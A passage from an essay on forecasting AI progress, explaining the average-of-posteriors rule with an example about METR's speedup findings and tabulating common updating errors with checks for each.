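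The average-of-posteriors rule applies to Zvi as well. Suppose he had been at 60% for a large speedup and 80% sure that METR would confirm it. If the confirmation moved him only to 70%, then a report finding little speedup should have moved him down to 20%, since 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. Someone who strongly expects confirming evidence and updates only a little when it arrives should update a lot when it doesn't. We can't know whether Zvi would have done so, because METR found what he expected.

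In a later post, Zvi agreed with the direction of the new forecasts but thought some people had changed theirs too much, too quickly, treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a serious possibility.

### Common errors and how to catch them

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. AI news is mostly weak evidence, so a forecaster who reacts a little to every release can change their forecast a lot over time and still update too slowly when something important happens.

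| Error | Check |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the ratios of signals that share a cause | Estimate how likely the second signal was once the first was known |
| Ignoring signals that fail to appear | Write down in advance what the forecast will be if nothing happens by the deadline |
| Waiting for evidence that is already likely | Average the forecasts expected after each outcome, and compare the result with today's |
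| Treating a new test or a corrected model as news about AI | Rerun the old forecast with the new method before adding new data |
| Treating an estimate as a fact | Ask how often the measurement would look like this if the claim were false |
| Crediting one report with months of old evidence | Reconstruct the forecast for the day before it came out |
| Reading a later median as proof that an early date is impossible | Ask for the probability of the early date itself |
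| Reacting about equally to weak and strong evidence | Write down the likelihood ratio before changing the forecast |
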